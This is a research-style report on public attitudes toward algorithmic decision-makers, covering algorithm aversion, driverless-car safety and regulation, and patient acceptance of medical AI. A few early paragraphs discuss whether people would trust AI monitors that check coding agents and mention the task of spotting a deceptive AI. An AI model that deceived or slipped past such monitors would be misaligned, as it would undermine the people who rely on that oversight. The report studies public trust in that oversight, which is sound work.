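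Results also vary widely around the averages. The supplement estimates that 80% of comparable new studies in the top left cell would find a *d* between −0.14 and 0.67, a range that includes a mild preference for humans. The studies it lists date from 2022 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about people who have grown used to chatbots. Aversion to AI was stronger in countries where more people use the internet. One would expect the reverse if unfamiliarity with digital technology were the main cause, although those countries differ from others in many ways.

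None of the listed studies appears to concern an AI that checks another AI, so applying the two conditions to such a monitor is an inference. Deciding whether a coding agent may delete a file requires no understanding of anyone's personal circumstances. People might also readily believe that software is better than a tired reviewer at reading thousands of commands. If they do, both conditions hold, and the public should slightly prefer the AI monitor.

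That prediction would fail if people thought that spotting a deceptive AI took human judgement, or suspected the monitor of having the same faults as the system it checks. It would also fail where the monitored AI makes decisions about individuals. A monitor that checks an AI handling benefit claims has to decide whether a particular family's claim was wrongly refused, and people may want a person to review that claim.

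### Bystanders and the people affected

Most people will never choose a monitor for an AI system or act on the monitor's warnings. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, from the American Marketing Association, summarises a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) that separates people who must decide whether to follow advice from bystanders who only evaluate it. Those who had to decide generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision felt distant, for example because it had little personal relevance.

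This suggests that the public might accept automated oversight more easily than a patient accepts a machine's diagnosis. The comparison is loose, though, because the bystanders in the meta-analysis judged the quality of content, such as a health plan written by AI, and not who should have authority over a powerful system. Citizens asked about authority may feel more like they have a decision to make. People also stop being bystanders when an agent's actions affect them directly, for example by deleting their records.

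Being affected by the decision seems to matter. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In two of their three studies, participants considered an AI system that would process welfare claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more of them. They rated their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and British participants would accept 5 points more. So people will accept a machine less accurate than a human if it offers something else they value.

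Benefit claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points on the scale in the American study and 5.7 in the British one. In the British study, Dong and colleagues paid participants for correctly predicting the other group's answers, but non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. Claimants' predictions about non-claimants were nearly correct. An opinion poll on AI oversight could mislead in the same way if most respondents had little to lose from a missed error.

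In the British study, when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, the average answer was 45.4, slightly on the human side of the midpoint. Some participants also read that claimants could ask for redress after an unfair rejection. They believed it, but it made no significant difference to their answers. This is some evidence against the idea that people want a human mainly so that they can appeal, though a sentence about appeals in a survey may be less reassuring than an appeals office with a record of overturning mistakes.

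Similarly, in experiments on sharing out scarce resources, people thought AI was more capable of impartiality than humans but still preferred a human to make the decision. This preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to possible human bias.

### Disbelief or dislike?

Someone who rejects the more accurate machine may not believe that it is more accurate, or may believe it and still dislike being judged by a machine. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates the two reasons with a model of a person who evaluates a piece of work. In simplified form, the person approves work from source *g*, which is either a human or an algorithm, if

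(1 − *w*)*m*<sub>g</sub> + *ws* ≥ *c*<sub>g</sub>.

Here *m*<sub>g</sub> is the quality the person expects from that source beforehand, *s* is how good this piece of work appears, and *c*<sub>g</sub> is the person's dislike of the source. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the evidence becomes clearer. Clearer evidence therefore reduces the effect of low expectations of a machine, but not the effect of dislike. If people still reject the machine when the evidence is overwhelming, dislike must be the reason.

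Dread could affect either part of this model. A person who dreads AI might expect it to do worse work, in which case convincing performance figures should reduce their resistance. Or dread might make any reliance on AI unpleasant, and then the figures would not help.

Antoniou tested the model by asking people to judge whether five answers to economics questions were correct. Some read that human economists had written the answers, and others read that AI chatbots had. Participants did not systematically favour the answers attributed to economists, so Antoniou found no sign that they expected less of the chatbots or disliked them. Higher expectations of the chatbots could in principle have offset a dislike of them, but Antoniou saw no evidence of this. The task also had little at stake. Antoniou cites a similar result from a study in which money was involved. Germann and Merkle (2023) found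 that participants cared mainly about returns and had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as their financial intermediary.

A much larger experiment found that disbelief explains a good deal of the preference for humans. In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) showed about 9,000 Americans pairs of decision-makers and asked which they preferred for decisions about pretrial release or bank loans. Each profile stated whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, the resulting rate of crime or unpaid loans, and the false-alarm rates for white and minority defendants or applicants. The researchers varied these features separately, so they could estimate the effect of the word "human" with stated performance held equal.

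On average people preferred the human, but this was due to a large group who believed that humans do better in the real world. A group of about the same size believed that algorithms do better, and they tended to prefer the algorithm, though slightly less strongly. The stated figures strongly influenced people's choices but didn't fully replace their existing beliefs. Keeping some of those beliefs can be reasonable, since a monitor's published detection rate may come from the company that sells it.

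Bansak and Paulson also found that a given rise in crime or false alarms counted about as heavily against a human as against an algorithm. By contrast, people often hold driverless cars to a stricter safety standard than human drivers.

### Small stakes and imagined choices

In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing their own forecasts. Some may have thought that using their own judgement was worth 40 cents. In the air-travel experiments, the difference was 20 cents or less. If people could lose their savings by choosing the less accurate option, they might care more about accuracy or feel more anxious about trusting a machine, so it is hard to say how they would choose.

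Other experiments ask people only to imagine a choice. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) cites earlier research in which a stated preference for human advice did not predict whether people used it. It also criticises some studies for giving participants no detailed information about the algorithm's accuracy, or less than they gave about the human's, which favours the human.

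However, people don't consistently favour the machine when they make real choices. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour, and the meta-analysis that AMA summarises found that people preferred humans only when they had to act on the advice. An experiment that showed participants the error rates of a human and an AI monitor would therefore need to let their choice affect something they owned, and also check that they believed the figures.

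### What changes people's minds

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's follow-up to their 2015 paper, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Participants again chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, with money at stake. Schaap and colleagues ran three experiments with 841 people on choices about money and romance. They found that people weighed control over the decision against the benefits of handing it over, with little sign that they rejected algorithms by default.

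An engineer who can override an AI monitor has this kind of control, but members of the public don't. The closest they might get is a say in what the monitor must block, and nobody has shown that taking part in a collective decision reassures people as much as adjusting a forecast themselves.

Information about performance makes some people more willing to choose an algorithm. Antoniou cites experiments by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) in which it made participants rely more on algorithms, though still less than they should have. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of situations. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not. According to a summary in The Living Library, at least a third of people in a series of surveys clearly preferred either a human or an algorithm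 and kept that preference after receiving brief information in favour of the other. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about themselves in a range of scenarios, especially when the algorithm offered a practical advantage.

Experience with a model can correct overly high expectations, but people in the 2015 experiments also saw the model make mistakes and held them against it. Those sessions were short, and people who used a monitor for months might come to judge it by its whole record.

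Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23, on roughly the same scale as Cohen's *d*, so the typical intervention helps only a little. Changing the setting where people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues single out two promising methods: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither involves telling people how often the algorithm is wrong, so both could make people as likely to accept a bad monitor as a good one.

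## Why are driverless cars held to a higher standard than human drivers?

Most experiments on algorithm aversion involved low stakes. Driverless taxis are a harder test because passengers trust them with their lives. Waymo, the best-known operator, has a much better published safety record than the average driver, yet most Americans say they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. People seem to demand more of machines than of human drivers, but the difference is smaller than it first appears, and much of the political opposition has other causes.

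### How safe the cars are

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares Waymo's cars, over about 50 million miles without a human driver, with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

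Picking out those crashes was the hard part, because companies and people report by different rules. Until 2025, a company had to report even a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, and a third of those with injuries. The researchers made the two records comparable in three steps:

1. They removed duplicates and reports in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. This eliminated about a quarter of the reports.
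2. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes, which involved several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. A crash that set off an airbag counted. One in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene did not. About 22% of the crashes qualified.
3. They calculated crash rates for Waymo alone, because the other companies don't publish their mileage. Waymo had 89 qualifying crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation.

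That is about 1.3 crashes per million driverless miles, which implies about four per million for human drivers. The human figure relies on judgement, but the comparison probably favours humans, because it includes all Waymo crashes that should have been reported but only the human crashes that were. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind these figures, also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, so they don't seem to avoid crashes by braking in ways that cause others.

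Waymo's own figures cover more driving, with 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about three crashes instead of 58. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses public crash reports, lets anyone download its data and has published its method in peer-reviewed journals.

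| Change in crashes per mile, compared with human drivers | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |
| All areas | −68% | −82% |

Waymo began limited service in Austin only in 2024, so the IIHS had data on few miles there. The San Francisco result is harder to explain. The two sources count different crashes over different years and use different human benchmarks. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for the 32% of human injury crashes that it assumes go unreported. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix, though its own cars did almost equally well in both cities. The San Francisco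 percentage therefore depends heavily on the estimate of how dangerous human driving is there. The overall 82% reduction is more robust, and would still be about 74% without the allowance for unreported crashes.

Neither set of figures is enough to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. One person dies on American roads for roughly every 80 or 90 million miles of driving, so average drivers would have caused about three deaths over the total distance Waymo's cars have driven. Waymo accepts that this is too little driving for a reliable comparison and doesn't report deaths separately.

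The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A sober and attentive driver should do better than average, but Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to estimate by how much. Someone who drives carefully therefore can't assume a Waymo would be 68% safer than they are. Little of the difference comes from Waymo's cars being newer. In an insurance claims study that Waymo cites, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years.

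### How much safer do people want them to be?

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, examined this question in three studies with a total of 4,566 Americans. In the first, 1,745 people imagined taking a ride with Uber or Lyft. Half read that the car would drive itself, and the other half read that a human would drive and that the company had worked out how safe each of its drivers was. Everyone then used a slider to set the minimum percentage by which the car or driver had to be safer than the average human for them to ride. Zero meant the same crash rate as the average driver, 50 meant half as many crashes, and 100 meant none.

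Only 11% of people would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than average. People were less willing to ride in a driverless car than with an equally safe human driver, and the difference was statistically clear when both were 75% or 90% safer than average. At the lowest safety level the preference reversed, perhaps because a few enthusiasts would ride in a driverless car no matter how unsafe it was.

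The other two studies asked what percentage of American drivers a driverless car or a human driver had to be safer than. The second study, with 896 people, found the same gap at all but the lowest levels of safety. In the third, with 1,925 people, the average requirement was 79% for a driverless car and 68% for a human. The median driver is safer than 50% of drivers, so people required driverless cars to be 29 points above the median and human drivers to be 18 points above it. Most of the 29-point margin therefore applied to human drivers too.

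Part of the reason may be that people think highly of their own driving. In the first study, the median participant believed that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In the second, the median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. If those beliefs were true, it would be sensible to refuse a car only 10% safer than average. In the first study, the odds of accepting a driverless car at the 75% mark were less than a quarter as high among people who rated their own driving above that mark as among those who rated themselves lower. However, both answers came from similar sliders, so a habit of choosing high numbers would also produce some of this link.

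The third study tested whether correcting people's inflated view of their own driving would lower the standard they set for driverless cars. Half of the participants learned that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. They rated their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the other participants, and they required less of human drivers. But they required about as much of driverless cars as the other participants did. Something other than overrating one's own driving seems to keep the standard for driverless cars high. Dread could be the reason, but Shariff and colleagues didn't measure it.

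This matters for AI monitors because few members of the public would compare a monitor with themselves. Most have never checked an AI agent's commands, so they have no inflated opinion of their skill at it, although a professional reviewer might well have one.

The answers are also old. Participants in the third study responded in May 2018, two years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. They couldn't yet hail a driverless car, so they gave up nothing by setting a high standard for one. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour could differ substantially.

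In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The American Automobile Association found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and Shariff and colleagues note that none of the other deaths received nearly as much attention. This fits Slovic's account of how a small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm people more than a large one in a familiar system. But the alarm had some basis, because Uber's test cars had driven far fewer miles than human drivers average per death, so even one death was real evidence that the cars were less safe.

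Shariff and colleagues suggest that people also hold driverless cars to a higher standard because people react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. They describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003), in which people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. People also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Counting both failures and harm, the second vaccine goes wrong only about half as often as the first.

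The vaccine result is closer to the case of an AI monitor than anything in the driving studies, because a monitor, like a vaccine, exists only to protect. If a monitor damaged a hospital's records while trying to stop a dangerous command, people might forgive it less readily than they would forgive a careless reviewer who let the command through. They might even prefer a monitor that catches less if it could never cause damage itself.

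### Does riding in one change people's minds?

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Of the few who had already ridden in one, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. In a University of Texas at Austin survey of 8,567 people, nearly 72% of past riders were at least somewhat comfortable, compared with roughly one in four Americans overall.

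Pew's figures don't show that riding in a driverless car reduces fear, because people choose whether to ride, and those who already feel comfortable are more likely to try it. The figures could look the same if no ride had ever changed anyone's mind. Suppose that about 7% of adults had always been comfortable with the idea, and that 30% of them had taken a ride, compared with 3% of everyone else. Then about 40% of riders and about 5% of non-riders would be comfortable, as Pew found. To measure the effect of riding, a researcher could offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and later question the whole group.

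Public opinion has not followed the safety record. In a Gallup poll reported by the Miami Herald, 13% of Americans regarded driverless vehicles as the safest option, down from 18% in 2018. Waymo drove nearly all of its driverless miles between those two polls. Most people have never ridden in one of the cars, so they have had little chance to become familiar with them. But the Gallup figure is also consistent with a simpler explanation than dread, that most people don't believe the cars are safer. Pew's question included no crash figures that might have changed their minds.

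### A paid human monitor in every car

Minneapolis came close to requiring human oversight of driverless taxis. In September 2026, four members of its city council proposed that each car carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor". The monitor would have had immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and would have earned at least the minimum wage. Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, reports that no other American city had proposed such a rule. The car would still have driven itself while the monitor watched, an arrangement called a human on the loop. Waymo, which was testing cars in the city with people behind the wheel, called the proposal a "de facto ban".

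The council approved the ordinance on 1 October (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*), but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, arguing that it made no sense to require a driver in a driverless car. On 15 October the council fell two votes short of the nine it needed to override the veto (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*). The ordinance's supporters said they would try again. The same week, neighbouring St. Paul ordered a study of possible rules.

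Supporters of the Minneapolis policy talked about work at least as much as about fear of driverless cars, so public fear may not fully explain it. The policy was called "Workers Drive Minneapolis" (KYMA, *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules*, 2026). In MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026), council member Jamal Osman argued that local drivers spend their earnings in the city, while money spent on Waymo rides goes back to Silicon Valley. A driver for Uber and Lyft told MPR News that many colleagues had put their whole lives into the industry.

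Rogelberg reports that unions elsewhere also say robotaxis take trips away from drivers without making roads safer, because the cars can't cope with severe weather or disrupted traffic. In February 2026, New York's governor withdrew a proposal to expand automated vehicles beyond New York City, and union leaders are still pushing to limit them. Better crash figures might weaken the unions' safety argument, but they wouldn't help a driver who expects to lose work, and they could even make that loss come sooner.

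Job worries extend beyond the people who drive for a living. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of answers from 4,631 US adults, which found low confidence in the cars' ability to get around cities and in their effect on driving and delivery jobs. If people object on both grounds, a poll that asks only whether they oppose driverless cars will overstate how much they fear them.

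### Harms that crash figures leave out

Some safety objections are not about crashes. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, though nobody reported any injuries, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Four days later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews in a letter to developers, quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and smoke.

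If a car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death won't appear in a crash database. A city could therefore accept every figure from the IIHS and still reasonably want tighter rules. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had welcomed Waymo onto the city's car-free Market Street in 2025. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he was standing beside a congressman who was proposing federal standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews. His change of position followed specific failures, which explain it better than a general dread of machines does.

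Cars that run the same software can also all fail in the same way at the same time, which human drivers rarely do even though they make more mistakes.

People also disagreed about whether the city or the state should make the rules. In March 2026, the City of Minneapolis (2026) wrote to state legislators to oppose part of a bill that would have barred cities from regulating driverless vehicles at all. The mayor who later vetoed the monitors wanted the state to take the lead, so this disagreement could also put people on opposite sides over the ordinance. Minnesota's traffic rules generally assume that a driver can answer for a crash, and MPR News reports that nobody has settled who would be legally responsible when there is no driver. A person in the driver's seat would give the police someone to question, even if that person could not have prevented the crash.

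Some groups openly ask for a higher standard. BikeMN's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Policy Position*, from a Minnesota cycling organisation, calls for automated systems to be the best operators on the road, and better than the average human driver. The group is concerned about cyclists and pedestrians, who have the least protection in a crash and bear the risk without choosing to ride. Involuntary exposure is one of the characteristics that make up dread in Slovic's ratings, and it is also a good moral reason to ask for more safety. Waymo's reported safety record partly meets this demand, with 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists.

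A council vote does not show how much each of these motives counted, and it reflects the views of politicians and organised groups more directly than those of the public. A strong enough safety record should eventually have satisfied supporters of the ordinance whose only motive was fear of the machine, but it could not have satisfied those who wanted to protect drivers' jobs.

### Watching a car that seldom crashes

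Experience with partly automated cars gives reason to doubt the assumption behind the Minneapolis ordinance, that a person in the driver's seat would make the car safer. Systems such as Ford's BlueCruise steer and control speed, but the driver must always stay alert and be ready to take over. The IIHS warns that drivers can lose focus because supervising such a system is monotonous, and that many trust the technology too much. Waymo's cars don't need this supervision in the conditions they are built for.

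A monitor in a Waymo would have even less to do than a driver using BlueCruise. The IIHS found a rate of about one police-reportable crash per 780,000 driverless miles. A monitor who rode 25,000 miles a year would wait about 31 years for a crash, and could do little about some crashes, such as being hit from behind at a red light. Few people could stay alert enough for that long to grab the wheel in time. They might also grab it at the wrong moment and cause a crash that the car would have avoided.

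The IIHS figures are not enough to tell whether supervision helped or hurt. A person was supervising the automation in 25 of Waymo's 89 qualifying crashes, but calculating a crash rate would also require the number of supervised miles.

A person in a driverless car could be more useful when the car has stopped than when it is moving. Someone who can drive could move a stalled Waymo out of an ambulance's way, and would have minutes to act instead of a fraction of a second. Waymo already has remote staff who give its cars extra information when the software requests it. This uses human judgement without requiring anyone to watch an uneventful road all day, but it only works if the software detects that it needs help. A car that drives past flares into an emergency scene may not have detected that.

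## Do patients accept a medical algorithm that no doctor checks?

Many patients would accept an algorithm that no doctor checks if it were good enough, but most would rather have a doctor involved as well. Medicine is a useful case because researchers have asked people to choose between options that differ in both accuracy and human presence, and because patients, unlike most citizens asked about AI oversight, would themselves be harmed by a mistake.

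### A rash, a photo booth and six facts

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a clinic, a booth photographs the rash and an AI model gives an initial diagnosis. Each respondent compared two such visits, picked one, and then did the same with five more pairs. All the visits cost the same, but they could differ in six ways:

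- the AI's performance, from worse than a general practitioner (GP) to better than a specialist
- whether a clinician was present
- whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had approved the AI
- whether the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious American hospital group, had certified it
- whether the local hospital had certified it
- what respondents learned about the data used to train it

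The researchers randomly varied each feature, a design called a conjoint experiment. As in Bansak and Paulson's study of decision-makers, this separates the effect of human involvement from the effect of performance. It also requires people to choose between desirable features, which ordinary polls rarely do.

Having a clinician present made respondents 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Since they chose one visit from each pair, they chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and about 41% of those without. These figures include pairs in which both visits had a clinician or neither did. When only one had a clinician, respondents would have chosen it about 68% of the time.

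Performance had a larger effect. Compared with an AI worse than a GP, one as good as a GP was 19.1 points more likely to be chosen, one as good as a specialist 24.8 points, and one better than a specialist 32.5 points. FDA approval and Mayo Clinic certification each added 11.1 points, and local certification added 7.8. When respondents explained their first choice in their own words, they most often mentioned the AI's performance (25.7%) and the clinician (22.7%). General dislike of AI was among the least common reasons that Bracic and colleagues list.

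### How much accuracy is a doctor worth?

The conclusion that performance mattered more than a clinician holds across the full range of performance, but more than half of the effect of performance comes from avoiding an AI worse than a GP. Moving from an AI as good as a GP to one better than a specialist adds only 13.4 percentage points, less than a clinician adds. The table sums the published effects in percentage points, starting from zero for a visit with no clinician and an AI worse than a GP.

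| AI performance | No clinician | Clinician present |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than a GP | 0 | 18.4 |
| As good as a GP | 19.1 | 37.5 |
| As good as a specialist | 24.8 | 43.2 |
| Better than a specialist | 32.5 | 50.9 |

On these figures, people would on average prefer a GP-level AI with a clinician (37.5) to a better-than-specialist AI without one (32.5). But they would prefer the better-than-specialist AI alone to a worse-than-GP AI with a clinician (18.4). So a clinician's presence matters to people roughly as much as the difference between a GP and a very good specialist. The figures can't show how many missed diagnoses people would accept in order to have a clinician, because respondents saw no error rates. One person may take "better than a specialist" to mean two more correct diagnoses in a hundred, and another twenty.

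The calculations assume that people value a clinician equally however good the AI is. The published averages can't confirm this, and people might care less about having a clinician when the AI outperforms specialists. Respondents may also have expected the clinician to catch the AI's mistakes, and so not have thought they were giving up any accuracy. A better experiment would tell respondents the accuracy of the whole visit, for example 95 correct diagnoses in 100 without a clinician and 92 with one.

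Every visit involved AI, so respondents couldn't ask for a doctor working alone. They chose between an AI with a human nearby and an AI by itself, which makes the experiment more relevant to oversight than most research on algorithm aversion. It also suggests that FDA approval and local certification together might substitute for the human. If their effects can be summed, the two would add 18.9 points, about the same as a clinician, although Bracic and colleagues warn that their design can't evaluate combinations of approvals.

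An AI that can be used without a doctor would help places where doctors are scarce or absent. Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, argues in Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?* that health systems shouldn't assume clinicians will have the time or skill to check an AI at every visit, or even be available.

### Patients who think they are exceptions

In a series of experiments in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to use care from an automated provider than from a human, and that differences in accuracy mattered less to them when the provider was a machine. They proposed that patients worry a machine will treat them as an average case and miss what is different about them, a concern they called uniqueness neglect. This could explain why people want a doctor to look at a rash, which dread doesn't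 easily explain. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more.

Longoni and colleagues also found that the resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. The effect of describing the care as personalised suggests that dread of machines doesn't fully explain the resistance.

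Later research supports the general idea, but less directly. Bracic and colleagues report that a 2021 study by Frank and colleagues found patients were more likely to prefer an AI's diagnosis when they believed human clinicians would ignore their unique characteristics. Patients can therefore have the same complaint about doctors. The meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues found that people preferred humans for tasks that seemed to need individual treatment, even if AI seemed more capable.

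The worry is sometimes correct, because an algorithm can be more accurate than doctors on average but less accurate for a particular group. Bracic and colleagues point to evidence that AI diagnoses skin conditions less accurately on some skin tones than on others. Their respondents preferred an AI trained on data representative of the US population by 11.9 points over one whose training data they knew nothing about. But they didn't prefer the AI with unknown training data over one trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients. Perhaps people who are told nothing about the data assume it is skewed.

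A patient with dark skin who wants a doctor to check the AI might want more accuracy, and error rates for people like them could be enough to satisfy them. Error rates would not satisfy a patient who believes that no statistic could describe them. Longoni and colleagues' experiments suggest that many people hold this belief less firmly than it may seem, since describing the care as personalised was enough to change their choices.

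### Half the readers, more of the cancers

Breast screening is the best test of whether AI can take over some of the checking doctors do of each other's work. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, so the second can catch what the first missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's national programme. The trial compared this double reading with a process that used AI to determine how much human reading each mammogram needed.

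The trial included 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. For half of them, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI therefore replaced the second reader for women it rated low-risk, but a radiologist still looked at every image.

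Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, so the false-alarm rate stayed at 1.5%. The trial also found 29% more cancers at screening and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The readers missed some of these cancers at screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Chance could easily produce this difference of about 82 cancers against 93, which headlines described as a 12% cut. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to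 show that the AI process was not appreciably worse, and it did.

This is strong evidence for letting software decide how much human checking each scan gets, but it doesn't show whether software should read scans alone, because the remaining radiologist may have caught mistakes the AI would have missed.

### What patients think of AI reading scans

Patients' attitudes fit the Swedish arrangement fairly well. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), 62.0% of about 12,650 patients felt positive about health facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis. The figure was 79.7% among those who called themselves AI experts and 46.2% among those who said they knew nothing about AI. This correlation is consistent with the idea that unfamiliarity increases resistance, but doesn't prove it.

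Support for medical AI falls when no doctor is involved, as it did in Quinnipiac's poll about medical scans. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (2025), a review, describes nine studies in which most patients preferred doctors and AI working together. In one, 166 of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening over a doctor alone or AI alone. But the review found that a minority of patients were willing to trust AI by itself, particularly if it was more accurate.

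In a small study of consultations before surgery, *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (2025), patients preferred a doctor who gave them poorer information to an AI that gave them much better information without any contact with a doctor. This included patients who had just had a consultation in which a doctor used ChatGPT. However, someone about to have an operation may want to meet the people responsible for it, which is different from wanting a person to check a scan.

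Answers that look like distrust of machines could also reflect concerns about responsibility and consent. In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, a study of AI that helps to diagnose prostate cancer from tissue samples, only 5 of 130 patients would refuse its use whatever they learned about it. Knowing who was ultimately responsible for the diagnosis was the factor that patients most often rated as important (82.0%). In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 participants thought it important to be involved in deciding whether AI was used in their care. One insisted on giving permission "even if it's 100% accurate", a demand that improving the AI would not meet but a consent form might.

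### An eye test without an eye doctor

Some patients already receive a diagnosis that no specialist has checked. People with diabetes need regular eye tests to catch damage to the retina, called diabetic retinopathy, before they lose sight. The FDA has cleared a system that a technician can operate and that diagnoses the condition on its own. Bracic and colleagues contrast this system with AI that only advises an eye specialist, whom many patients would struggle to see.

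In the trial that supported the first such clearance, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. It identified 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It therefore misses some disease and sends roughly one in eleven patients it should have cleared to a specialist. But it can also detect disease in patients who would never have made an appointment with a specialist.

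Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) measured that advantage in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. They randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye test during a diabetes clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye test, compared with 22% of the referral group.

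This shows what people do when offered an automated test, which is better evidence than a poll. But the patients had agreed to join a trial, and the AI test was much more convenient than the alternative, so the result can't show that they would have chosen it over a specialist who was just as easy to see. Clinic staff were also present, though none of them interpreted the image. Patients may readily accept an unchecked algorithm when it fills a gap in care that they otherwise receive from people.

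### Utah's experiment in removing the doctor

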